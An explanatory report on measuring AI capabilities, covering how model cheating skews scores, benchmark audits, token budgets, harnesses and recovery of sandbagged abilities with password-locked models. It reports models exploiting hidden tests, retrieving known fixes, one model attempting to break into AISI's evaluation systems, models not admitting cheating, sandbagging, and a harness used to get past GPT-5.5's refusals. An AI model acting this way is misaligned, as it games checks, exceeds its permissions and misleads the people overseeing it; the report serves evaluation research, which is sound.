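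METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, some of the model's intermediate submissions included exploits that revealed the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

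| How METR counts the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The top of the middle interval is about five and a half years of full-time work.

The same runs can give very different horizons depending on how METR scores cheating. Suppose a model makes six runs at a 16-hour task, succeeding honestly in two, cheating in three and failing in one. Its success rate is two in six if the cheating runs count as failures, two in three if METR discards them, and five in six if they count as successes. To keep the arithmetic easy, let β be 1, so that doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. The horizon is then 16 hours multiplied by the odds, which gives 8, 32 or 80 hours respectively, a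 tenfold range.

Each rule for scoring runs in which the model cheated assumes something about how it would have done otherwise. Counting those runs as failures assumes it would always have failed, and counting them as successes assumes it would always have succeeded. Discarding them assumes it would have succeeded as often as in its honest runs, which overestimates its success rate if it cheats mostly when stuck.

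METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. All of them depend on which runs the reviewers recognised as cheating. The estimate that discards those runs has no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, so it relies heavily on extrapolation from the other tasks. The figure of over 270 hours is also far above 16 hours, the length beyond which METR considers its current tasks unreliable. The 11.3-hour figure is the closest to a lower bound, but even it would be too high if the reviewers missed some cheating.

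METR still concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. It based this upper limit mostly on other test scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, rather than on its own test. OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

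### What the model could have done honestly

An evaluator who wants to know which guess is closest can close the loophole and run the test again. Naman Jain did this in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* with SWE-bench Pro, where a model has to make changes that programmers have already made to real software. Jain works for Cursor, which sells a coding tool and has its own model, Composer 2.5. He had an AI auditor read all 731 attempts by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. The auditor didn't know which had passed.

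In 63% of the successful attempts, the agent was judged to have retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. Most of the time it found the fix on the public web, and in other cases it searched the project's own history for the later change that solved the problem. In a related test, one agent couldn't reproduce a bug with the copy of the program on its machine, guessed that the bug had already been solved, and went looking for the fix.

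Jain then removed the project history and blocked almost all internet access, and the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Counting the 63% of passes that used a retrieved fix as failures would have lowered the score much further, to about 32%. The model could evidently have solved most of those problems without looking up the fix.

An invalid pass is therefore weak evidence that the model couldn't have solved the problem legitimately. But 73.0% could still overstate the model's ability, because blocking internet access doesn't stop it from using fixes it memorised in training. It would also be rash to draw the same conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol, since a model may look up the answer to an easy problem to save effort, but cheat on a day-long one because it can't finish otherwise.

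Jain has a commercial interest in the subject, but the largest drop he measured on this test was in his employer's model, Composer 2.5, which fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 fell by less than one point.

### Whether cheating demonstrates a capability

A model that passes a test by extracting hidden source code has still shown that it can extract the code, which may itself be worrying. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a hacking test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The model being tested wrote code, ran it on an outside internet service, and used it to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems, which triggered a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have worked against less secure systems.

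When such an attempt succeeds, it is a valid lower bound on a different ability from the one being tested. If the evaluator set task t and the model instead completed another task, t′, such as breaking into the scoring software, the result should count towards t′, not t.

How much t′ matters depends on whether the trick would work outside the test. A model that gains control of the machine it is running on might do the same inside a company. But reading a file of expected answers won't help a model fix a bug that nobody has fixed, because no such file exists for that bug. A real attacker won't keep to the intended route, so if real targets have the same weakness as the test, an evaluator has good reason to report the unplanned route as a dangerous capability in its own right, even while excluding it from the original score.

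Whether a model chooses to cheat is a matter of propensity, though, and varies with the instructions. METR believes that its prompts and the wording of its tasks affect how often models cheat, and Jain saw more attempts when he told models to keep working without stopping. A model that rarely cheats may therefore be just as capable of cheating as one that does it constantly.

### Three audits

Cheating mostly inflates scores. Audits of three well-known tests in 2026 also found many tasks that marked good work as wrong.

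SWE-bench Verified is an older coding test of the same kind as SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI had created it in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of the 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems:

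- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details of the solution that the instructions didn't require. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One problem described a single fault, but its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had a mixture of faults.

These 82 problems are 16.4% of the test. If no model could pass any of them honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Almost all the problems that a model at that level still failed might be broken ones, so its failures would be very weak evidence of its limits.

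The audit also found evidence that memory helped models pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the instructions didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. Memory is especially helpful when a test is badly written, because it supplies details that a model can't work out from the instructions.

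OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, confirming 200 as broken (27.4% of the test). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so both figures could be too low. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of every task, estimates that 15–24% are unsolvable.

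A "broken" task can still be solvable. The engineers picked lenient tests, which let incomplete work pass, as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Lenient tests raise scores, while the more common faults, such as strict tests and vague instructions, lower them.

Together with Jain's results, this audit implies that Opus 4.8 passed more than half of the 200 tasks that OpenAI's agents confirmed as broken. Its 87.1% is about 637 passes and 94 failures, so even if all 94 failures were among those 200 tasks, it passed at least 106 of them. Lenient tests account for only about 30 of the 200, so the model passed at least 76 tasks with some other fault. It may have guessed well on some of these, but looking up the original fix would explain such passes better.

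FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems written by experts. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which describes the finished revision of 12 June, puts the figure at 42%. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. In Tier 4, the hardest tier, 19 of the original 50 problems were faulty, of which Epoch corrected 12 and removed 7.

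Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that correcting the benchmark raised models' scores but left their ranking much the same. So the errors had mostly made models look worse than they were. Someone comparing two models on the old version would probably have ranked them correctly, but someone using the old scores as an upper bound on either model's ability would have set it too low.

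### A worked example

In a hypothetical test, a model attempts each of 100 tasks once and passes 40. Reviewers find that 6 of the passes are invalid and that 10 of the tasks are unsolvable. If none of the invalid passes was on an unsolvable task, 90 fair tasks remain, with 34 valid passes, 6 invalid passes and 50 genuine failures.

| Calculation | Result | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|
| 40 / 100 | 40% | The recorded score, which bounds nothing |
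| 34 / 100 | 34% | A lower bound for the test as written |
| 34 / 90 | 37.8% | A lower bound for the fair tasks |
| 34 / 84 | 40.5% | An estimate that leaves out the 6 invalid passes; not a bound |
| 40 / 90 | 44.4% | The most the model could have scored in this run if all 6 invalid passes had been honest successes |

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) calls the share of passes that are unearned the integrity gap, which is 6 out of 40 here, or 15%. The recorded 40% is close to the corrected 37.8% only because the effects of the unearned passes and the 10 unsolvable tasks happen to partly cancel out. With 2 unsolvable tasks instead of 10, the corrected figure would be 34.7%.

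The 44.4% looks like an upper bound, but it covers only this run, with these tools and this token budget.

The lower bound also applies only to these 90 tasks. The 34 successes are a rate of about 38%, with a usual statistical margin of about 10 percentage points each way, so a cautious evaluator would claim only a success rate of at least about 28% on other tasks of the same kind.

### How evaluators can check a pass

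The most direct check is to read the transcript, the full record of what the model did. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for every capability result it publishes. It knows of no successful cheating in those results, but it doesn't claim its reviewers catch everything.

Asking the model whether it cheated is much less reliable. Every model in AISI's study tried to cheat in some of the hacking tests. When AISI asked afterwards, the models didn't consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

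Since a test can involve a thousand runs or more, most evaluators use software to choose which transcripts people read. METR searches for keywords, has language models flag suspicious runs, and gives the flagged runs to several human reviewers. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, one AI judge labels each pass legitimate or unearned, and a second challenges the label. The second judge tries to prove a violation when the label is legitimate and tests whether the evidence is sound when the label is unearned.

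Reviews have found very different rates of cheating. CAISI found in logs from its 2025 tests that at least 0.1% of attempts at SWE-bench Verified had succeeded through cheating. Jain found that 63% of successes on SWE-bench Pro involved cheating. The models, tests and methods all differ, so the two numbers don't show a trend, but an evaluator can't assume that last year's rate applies to a new model.

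A transcript may show nothing unusual if the model memorised the answer in training. Private or newly written tasks are the best protection against that, and OpenAI also suggests testing whether a model can reproduce details of a task before it starts work. Private tasks can still contain mistakes, though, and outsiders can't report a wrong answer to a question they have never seen. Nearly all of FrontierMath was private when Epoch found errors in 42% of it.

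Evaluators can also check for cheating by giving a model tests it can pass only by cheating. NIST describes researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic who built impossible versions of common tests, on which some leading models cheated in a majority of cases.

Repeated runs help separate ability from luck. One success without a loophole or a memorised answer proves that the model can do the task, but more runs are needed to estimate how often. METR found that GPT-5, on tasks of roughly its own time horizon, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A single run of each task would not have shown this. Repetition doesn't rule out a loophole or a memorised answer, since either can work every time.

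It is more useful to rerun the tasks with invalid passes after fixing the fault that allowed them. In the worked example, suppose the evaluator closes the loophole and reruns the 6 tasks, and the model passes 4 of them without cheating. The model has now passed 38 of the 90 fair tasks, which raises the lower bound on those tasks from 37.8% to 42.2%. This bound is for one attempt per task, plus a rerun where the evaluator found cheating.

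## How much scores rise with more computing, more attempts and better tools

A valid score can still be far below what the same model would get with a larger token budget, more attempts or a better harness. The standard example used to be the 2024 jump in GPT-4 Turbo's CyberSecEval 2 score with a better harness. That result is now dated, since it concerned one old model and one kind of software flaw. Barnett and Thiergart noted at the time that scores on other tests tended to rise more gradually when people reran the same model. In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues at AISI measured such gains much more systematically, across 12 models and seven benchmarks, without changing any model's weights.

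### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

The main experiment ran Anthropic's Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in the same simple harness. Each model attempted up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks: SWE-bench Pro, FrontierMath, TerminalBench (command-line jobs), HealthBench (medical questions with marking schemes by doctors) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many academic subjects). For hacking, the researchers reused AISI's earlier runs on 71 short tasks and on The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network.

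The models got three kinds of extra help. The token cap per run was 5 to 30 million on the main benchmarks and 50 or 100 million on the hacking benchmarks. When the working record passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary to replace the earlier part. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, but the run ended early if a second model judged three consecutive answers to be the same.

Each model made five runs at each task under each of two conditions. In one, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. In the other, it received feedback on whether the answer was right, and the run stopped at the first right answer. In both conditions, a run counted as a success if *any* of its answers was right. This scoring is generous to the condition without feedback, because a user with a dozen answers and no way to check them wouldn't know which to use. When the researchers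 counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

The table gives the average gain from the budget that published evaluations typically use to the largest budget in the study.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 percentage points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 percentage points |
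| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 percentage points |
| SWE-bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 percentage points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points on its own scale |

The FrontierMath figure is rough. The study used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so each one changes the score by more than 8 percentage points. The reported spread around the average gain is also nearly as large as the gain.

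AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary for general readers, gives a much larger gain of about 25% for the two programming benchmarks, without specifying whether this is in percentage points or a relative increase. The gains differ mainly because the summary's figure starts from 1 million tokens, while the table's figures start from 7.3 or 16 million. Most of the improvement on those two benchmarks therefore comes before the point where published evaluations with larger token budgets stop, and an evaluator who stops at 1 million tokens misses it.

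### Where the curves levelled off

McFadyen and colleagues plotted each model's success rate against the tokens it had used. To decide whether a curve was still rising at the cap, they took the gain from the last doubling of the budget and converted it to a rate per tenfold increase:

g = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2.

A curve counted as having levelled off if g was below 1 percentage point. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, the last doubling must have added less than 0.3 points. This is a strict test. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, one extra success adds 0.2 points and two add 0.4, so a curve counts as rising if the last doubling adds just two successes out of 500 runs.

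By this measure, all ten models were still improving on the short hacking tasks at 50 million tokens, and all six on TerminalBench at 10 million. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million. The other two had levelled off, probably for opposite reasons. Sonnet 4.5 was stuck at a low score, while Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. Results on the remaining three benchmarks were mixed. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, for example, five of the six models levelled off between 64,000 and 5 million tokens.

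A curve that is still rising at the cap is easy to interpret, because the score there is a lower bound and a larger budget would probably raise it. However, each further gain takes more tokens than the last. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. It suggests that a model might go from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. At that rate, about 5.4 points per doubling, the model would need about 2.4 billion tokens to reach 60%.

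A plateau is harder to interpret, because it might mean that the model can't do the remaining tasks, but the test itself can also cause it. If a harness allows 50 actions, the curve goes flat once the model has taken them, even if it has tokens left. A time limit has the same effect. A harness that deletes old messages can leave the model repeating work it has already done, so that extra tokens don't raise its score.

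The stopping rule in the AISI study probably contributed to some of the plateaus. When the model got no feedback, every HealthBench run and 92% of the SWE-bench Pro runs ended because it was repeating or nearly repeating itself, and hardly any runs used up their tokens. A larger token cap would have made no difference to the runs that ended this way, but a prompt that forced the model to try a different approach might have.

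In the earlier notation, an evaluator who raises the token budget tries a series of procedures in E that differ only in that budget. If the score stops rising, the evaluator has good evidence about larger budgets in the same harness, but much weaker evidence about the rest of E.

Plateaus do seem common, though. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance levelled off past some number of tokens for models from every release period it examined. It also estimates that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times as much compute when the model is used. More tokens can therefore replace some training, but only inefficiently, which can support an argument for an upper bound.

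### Why newer models gained more

Until late 2025, larger token budgets rarely changed hacking results much. According to AISI, older models lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and planned badly over long tasks, so they mostly kept failing when given more tokens. Models from November 2025 onwards could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

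McFadyen and colleagues split the improvement from one generation of models to the next into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, which excludes most lucky successes. Reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs for them. Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, greater reliability on all but HealthBench, and greater efficiency on only four. Newer models gained more from larger budgets mainly because they could finish hard tasks, which take many tokens and which older models never finished at any budget.

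Progress was uneven across tasks. AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, so an evaluator can't assume that a new model can do everything the previous one could.

A small budget can also hide how fast models are improving. AISI estimates time horizons for hacking at an 80% success rate, whereas METR uses 50%. For the best recent models, the horizon is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Across the past year's models, the horizon grew about 60% faster with the larger budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that it doubled every 40–50 days with the larger budget and every 67–91 days with the smaller.

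### Longer tasks need more tokens

These horizons depend so much on the budget because long tasks use more tokens. AISI took 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, found the cheapest successful run at each, and compared its token count with the time a skilled person would need. The relationship was roughly a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^k, with k between about 0.7 and 1.0.

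If the number of tokens a task needs grows as its length to the power k, a ten-hour task needs ten times as many tokens as a one-hour task when k is 1, and about five times as many when k is 0.7. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model finished the 20-hour attack in The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a failure at 2.5 million would have been almost no evidence that a model couldn't finish it with a larger budget.

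AISI illustrates the law by saying that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. These round numbers don't fit the formula well. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so even with k at its highest, token use should rise about 60-fold, not a thousandfold. The exponent is a better guide, but it was fitted to widely scattered points in only two fields, from tasks that some model had already solved.

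Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for using more compute. A longer task takes more compute because it involves more work, as it would for a human. Inference scaling means using extra compute to make a model succeed at tasks that are otherwise too hard for it, and it usually brings worse returns. The essay suggests that in fields where answers are easy to check, eight times the compute might double the length of task a model can do. AISI's hacking results show a better return. A token budget 20 times larger made the time horizon seven times longer, which means the horizon doubled for roughly every tripling of the budget. Some of the attempts that failed at 2.5 million tokens presumably just ran out of tokens before finishing.

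### More answers, and knowing which is right

Letting models submit more than one answer raised success rates on all five main benchmarks in the study by McFadyen and colleagues. Average gains over the first answer ranged from 6.4 percentage points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. Three or four answers were enough to get most of the gain on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-bench Pro, but Humanity's Last Exam required 12 or 13.

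Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated answers added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-bench Pro, they added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether a model eventually succeeded on the other three benchmarks, although on TerminalBench models got most of their gain by the fifth answer with feedback and by the fourteenth without.

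A likely reason is that a model with a wrong but plausible answer tends to keep giving it. Telling the model that the answer is wrong gives it a reason to try something else. This helps less when the model can check the answer itself, for instance by running the program it has written.

The score with feedback shows what a real user could get only if that user can check answers. Hackers usually can, a programmer may have a set of tests, and a mathematician can run a formal proof through proof-checking software. On Humanity's Last Exam, the feedback comes from an examiner with an answer sheet. A user who had the answers wouldn't need the model, so few people could get the 25.2-point gain in practice.

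An evaluator can also split a fixed number of tokens across several separate runs. At the largest token budgets, using ten shorter runs instead of one long one raised the chance of at least one success from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench (where success meant an above-median answer). The gain was only about 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro, where a tenth of the budget is often too little to make progress. The newest models gained least from splitting. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did slightly better with one long run.

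No single way to divide a computing budget between longer runs and more attempts is best for every task. A team could wrongly conclude that a model can't do a task if the team only repeats short runs when the model would finish in one long run, or makes only one long run when the task needs a fresh start.

### The same model in two harnesses

McFadyen and colleagues used one harness throughout, which they describe as deliberately simple. The choice of harness can make a large difference to scores. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions, and the score depends on how few actions the player takes compared with people. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a best score of 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

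ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives every company's model the same Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations.

The two best scores came from different reasoning settings, but this explains very little of the gap between them. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the first harness and 98.6% in the second, the Provider Adapter. Even with reasoning switched off, it scored 96.7% in the second. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

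OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest messages instead of deleting them, the score rose to 38.3% and the model produced about a sixth as many tokens.

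The published comparison doesn't show how much the summaries contributed, because OpenAI made both changes together. OpenAI also has an interest in higher scores. But ARC Prize later ran its own test of Astra and found a large effect in the same direction. Together, the two results are a clear example of a test counting poor memory handling as poor reasoning. An evaluator who responded to the low score by buying more tokens in the official harness would not have fixed that problem.

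Astra's 99.9% score is the better lower bound on what it can do for a developer who can use OpenAI's features. Its 62.7% score is the one to compare with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because both came from the Standard harness on the same private games. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared 99.9% with 7.8% and so credited the new model with an improvement that came partly from the software around it.

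### What one success costs

Irregular proposes a measure called cost per success for users who can keep trying. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If an attempt costs c on average and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost of a success is c/p.

The following results are for an imaginary hacking task. The prices are consistent with AISI's, which averaged about $10 per run with a cap of 50 million tokens. An attempt ends when it succeeds, so the average attempt costs a little less than one that uses the whole budget.

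| Token cap | Success rate | Average cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 0.5% | $0.40 | $80 |
| 10 million | 10% | $2 | $20 |
| 50 million | 30% | $9 | $30 |
| 100 million | 32% | $16 | $50 |

As the token limit for each attempt rises, the cost per success falls at first, because very short attempts almost never work. It later rises, because the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular found this pattern on their hard tasks, and suggest that evaluators look for the limit with the lowest cost per success to avoid overspending.

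That point is useful for estimating what an attack would cost, but a poor place to stop measuring capability. In the example, it is at 10 million tokens, where the model succeeds 10% of the time, but with a larger budget it can reach 30%. An attacker might still prefer the smaller budget, because five $2 attempts, if independent, have a 41% chance of at least one success, compared with 30% for a single $9 attempt.

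This works only if checking is cheap. If an expert has to spend $50 worth of time checking each attempt, the cost per success rises to $520 at 10 million tokens and about $197 at 50 million, so the longer attempts become cheaper per success. A low success rate is enough for a user who can recognise a success cheaply, can try again without penalty, and can afford somewhat more than the average cost, c/p, in case of bad luck. At $10 per attempt and a 2% success rate, the average cost is $500, but a 95% chance of at least one success requires a budget for 149 attempts, or about $1,490, which is very little for an organised group.

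Mathematics provides a real example with a much higher price. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested five models on 68 unsolved conjectures, mostly posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets software check every step of a proof. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 and the other four models solved none. The whole run cost about $20,000, or roughly $10,000 per success.

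The researchers then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets and different settings, which raised the total number of solved conjectures to 5. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved conjecture. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) states that the 5 isn't a benchmark score, since the attempts followed no fixed protocol. The 5 is still a valid lower bound, because the software verified the proofs.

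The conjectures varied more in difficulty than the averages show. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, at an average cost of $159, but solved problems 548 and 571 in only one of three attempts each. Another 56 conjectures remained unsolved after only about three attempts each. By the earlier formula for repeated failures, three failures in a row can't rule out a success rate as high as 63%.

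An accounting mistake in the main run shows how much a score can depend on the spending cap. Astra's prices weren't yet public, so the harness calculated its costs at an older model's rates, and attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran to about $550. In one of them, Astra disproved problem 1, which Erdős dated to 1931, at a true cost of $405. Adamczewski and Bloom excluded this result from the score, but with a cap of $410, Astra would have solved 3 problems.

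Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them through OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. A rough limit of 2 out of 68 for AI in general would therefore have been wrong within two months, though this doesn't show what Astra could have done with more money.

### Curves for capability, fixed budgets for comparison

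Evaluators should publish the whole curve of score against budget, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend, along with their rules on repeated answers, feedback and separate runs. Readers can then see whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out, and look up the score at the budget a particular attacker could afford. Many evaluators don't publish even the one budget they used. Of 61 published sources the researchers checked, 42 gave no token limit and 57 gave no limit on the number of turns.

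Curves of score against computing take a lot of computing to produce, so AISI is trying to forecast high-budget results from shorter runs. It is also working on what it calls minimum informative budgets, which it would find by checking whether more computing still lets a model solve new tasks. This would help an evaluator tell whether a model scored low because it is weak or because it had too little computing. A forecast from short runs could still miss a task that no model solves before using 30 million tokens.

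Fixed budgets are still the right choice for some purposes, such as comparing models. OpenAI says that a claim about capability needs the strongest credible setup, including the tools and budget that a capable user would have. A comparison between models needs the same tasks, scoring and budget for all of them, and either one shared harness or a standard set chosen in advance. Otherwise a model may score higher because its engineers worked longer on the harness. OpenAI cites METR's time horizons as a good use of a fixed setup, since METR retested models when it changed its task suite and software.

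A claim about safeguards needs to be tested against the strongest attack that the relevant adversary could mount, which may include a custom harness. When AISI's experts tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, they found a way past its refusals and then built a harness that reapplied it at every step of a long task. A test with single prompts could have failed to show how serious the weakness was.

McFadyen and colleagues would also compare models at equal budgets, but across a wide range of budgets. Two models can score similarly at a single small budget even though one would score much higher than the other with more tokens.

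A more basic problem with academic research is that many papers test models well behind the best available. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They used Epoch AI's index of overall capability to compare the models tested with the best public model at the time of testing. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. By comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scores 7.9 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out nine months earlier.

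The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't give their test dates, so the audit had to estimate them. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Just 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on, yet about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the studies, so they can't say how many of the reported failures a stronger model would have repeated. Some failures would probably remain, since HealthBench scores barely changed with more tokens. But when a paper reports that "AI" cannot diagnose a disease after giving one old model a single try with its reasoning off, the result is only a lower bound on what that model can do, and it shows very little about the limits of other models.

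## Whether tests can recover ability that a model does not show

Bigger token budgets and better harnesses help a model that is already using its abilities. They may not help a model that has an ability but doesn't use it, either because nobody has found the right prompt or because the model is sandbagging. An evaluator who searches for such an ability and finds nothing needs to know how often the search would have found one that was there. Researchers can estimate this by hiding an ability in a model and checking which methods recover it.

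### Models locked with a password

In 2024, Greenblatt and Roger built models that hide abilities, because they knew of too few natural cases to study. These password-locked models do a task well when the prompt contains a certain password, and about as badly as a much weaker model when it doesn't. The researchers have the password, so they can measure performance with and without it. They then try to raise the score without using the password, as an evaluator would have to.

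Suppose the model scores L when locked, P with the password, and R after the attempt to recover its ability. The share of the hidden ability recovered is

(R − L) / (P − L).

If a model solves 10% of problems when locked, 60% with the password and 50% after some training, the training has recovered 80% of the hidden performance. A locked model has already shown the ability when given the password, whereas with an ordinary model nobody could be sure whether the training had recovered an ability or taught a new one.

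The main experiments used models from DeepSeek and Mistral with about 7 billion parameters (weights) each. The researchers fine-tuned them on varying numbers of good demonstrations.

| Task | Problems | Result of training on good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | One demonstration often recovered most of the ability |
| Maths | 12,500 | One demonstration often recovered most of the ability |
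| Explaining the mistake in a piece of code | 3,726 | A few gave most of the gain, but no number reached the password level |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 15,439 | Recovery took a few hundred demonstrations |

Greenblatt and Roger suggest that MMLU needed more demonstrations because each answer is a single letter, which carries little information and is easy to memorise. On the mistake-finding task, the model probably couldn't imitate the demonstrations well. Training on the kind of answers the model gives with the password brought it very close to the password level on every task, but an evaluator with a real model wouldn't have such answers.

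Training on one locked subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each had its own password, although results on MMLU varied by subject. Demonstrations from a subject that was not locked were not very effective. An evaluator who trains a model only on tasks where it already shows its full ability may therefore fail to recover a hidden ability.

### Poor demonstrations and rare successes

Good demonstrations may not exist for the most worrying tasks, so Greenblatt and Roger also trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weak model that is often wrong. The locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often performed far worse than they did with the password, and adding more of these demonstrations didn't close the gap. Greenblatt and Roger point out that this weakens the evidence from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, in which the company fine-tuned the model on demonstrations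 from an earlier Claude.

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to recognise good answers. In one version, the model attempted 640 problems and the researchers trained it on its 64 best answers. They repeated this for 50 rounds. This recovered most of the ability on the two coding tasks, but only if the locked model started out good enough. It did worse on maths, where the locked model rarely found a right answer.

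The starting success rate affects how many right answers the model can learn from. At a 5% success rate, 640 attempts give about 32 right answers. At 0.1%, there is a 53% chance that a round of 640 attempts gives none. Even if it gives one, the other 63 answers in the training set are wrong. A model that deliberately avoided succeeding (exploration hacking) would leave the evaluator with the same shortage of right answers.

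Greenblatt and Roger used tiny models on a toy task to test whether these locks came off easily because they had been added to finished models. Models locked from the beginning of their training took two to four times as many examples to unlock, but that was still a small number.

### Larger models and a harder lock

*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Felix Hofstätter, Teun van der Weij and colleagues, compared three ways to recover ability that a model does not show: prompting, fine-tuning and steering. Steering means changing a model's internal activity while it runs, usually by adding a fixed pattern to that activity. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that in this comparison, prompting and fine-tuning could both recover ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on code, and steering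 failed on both.

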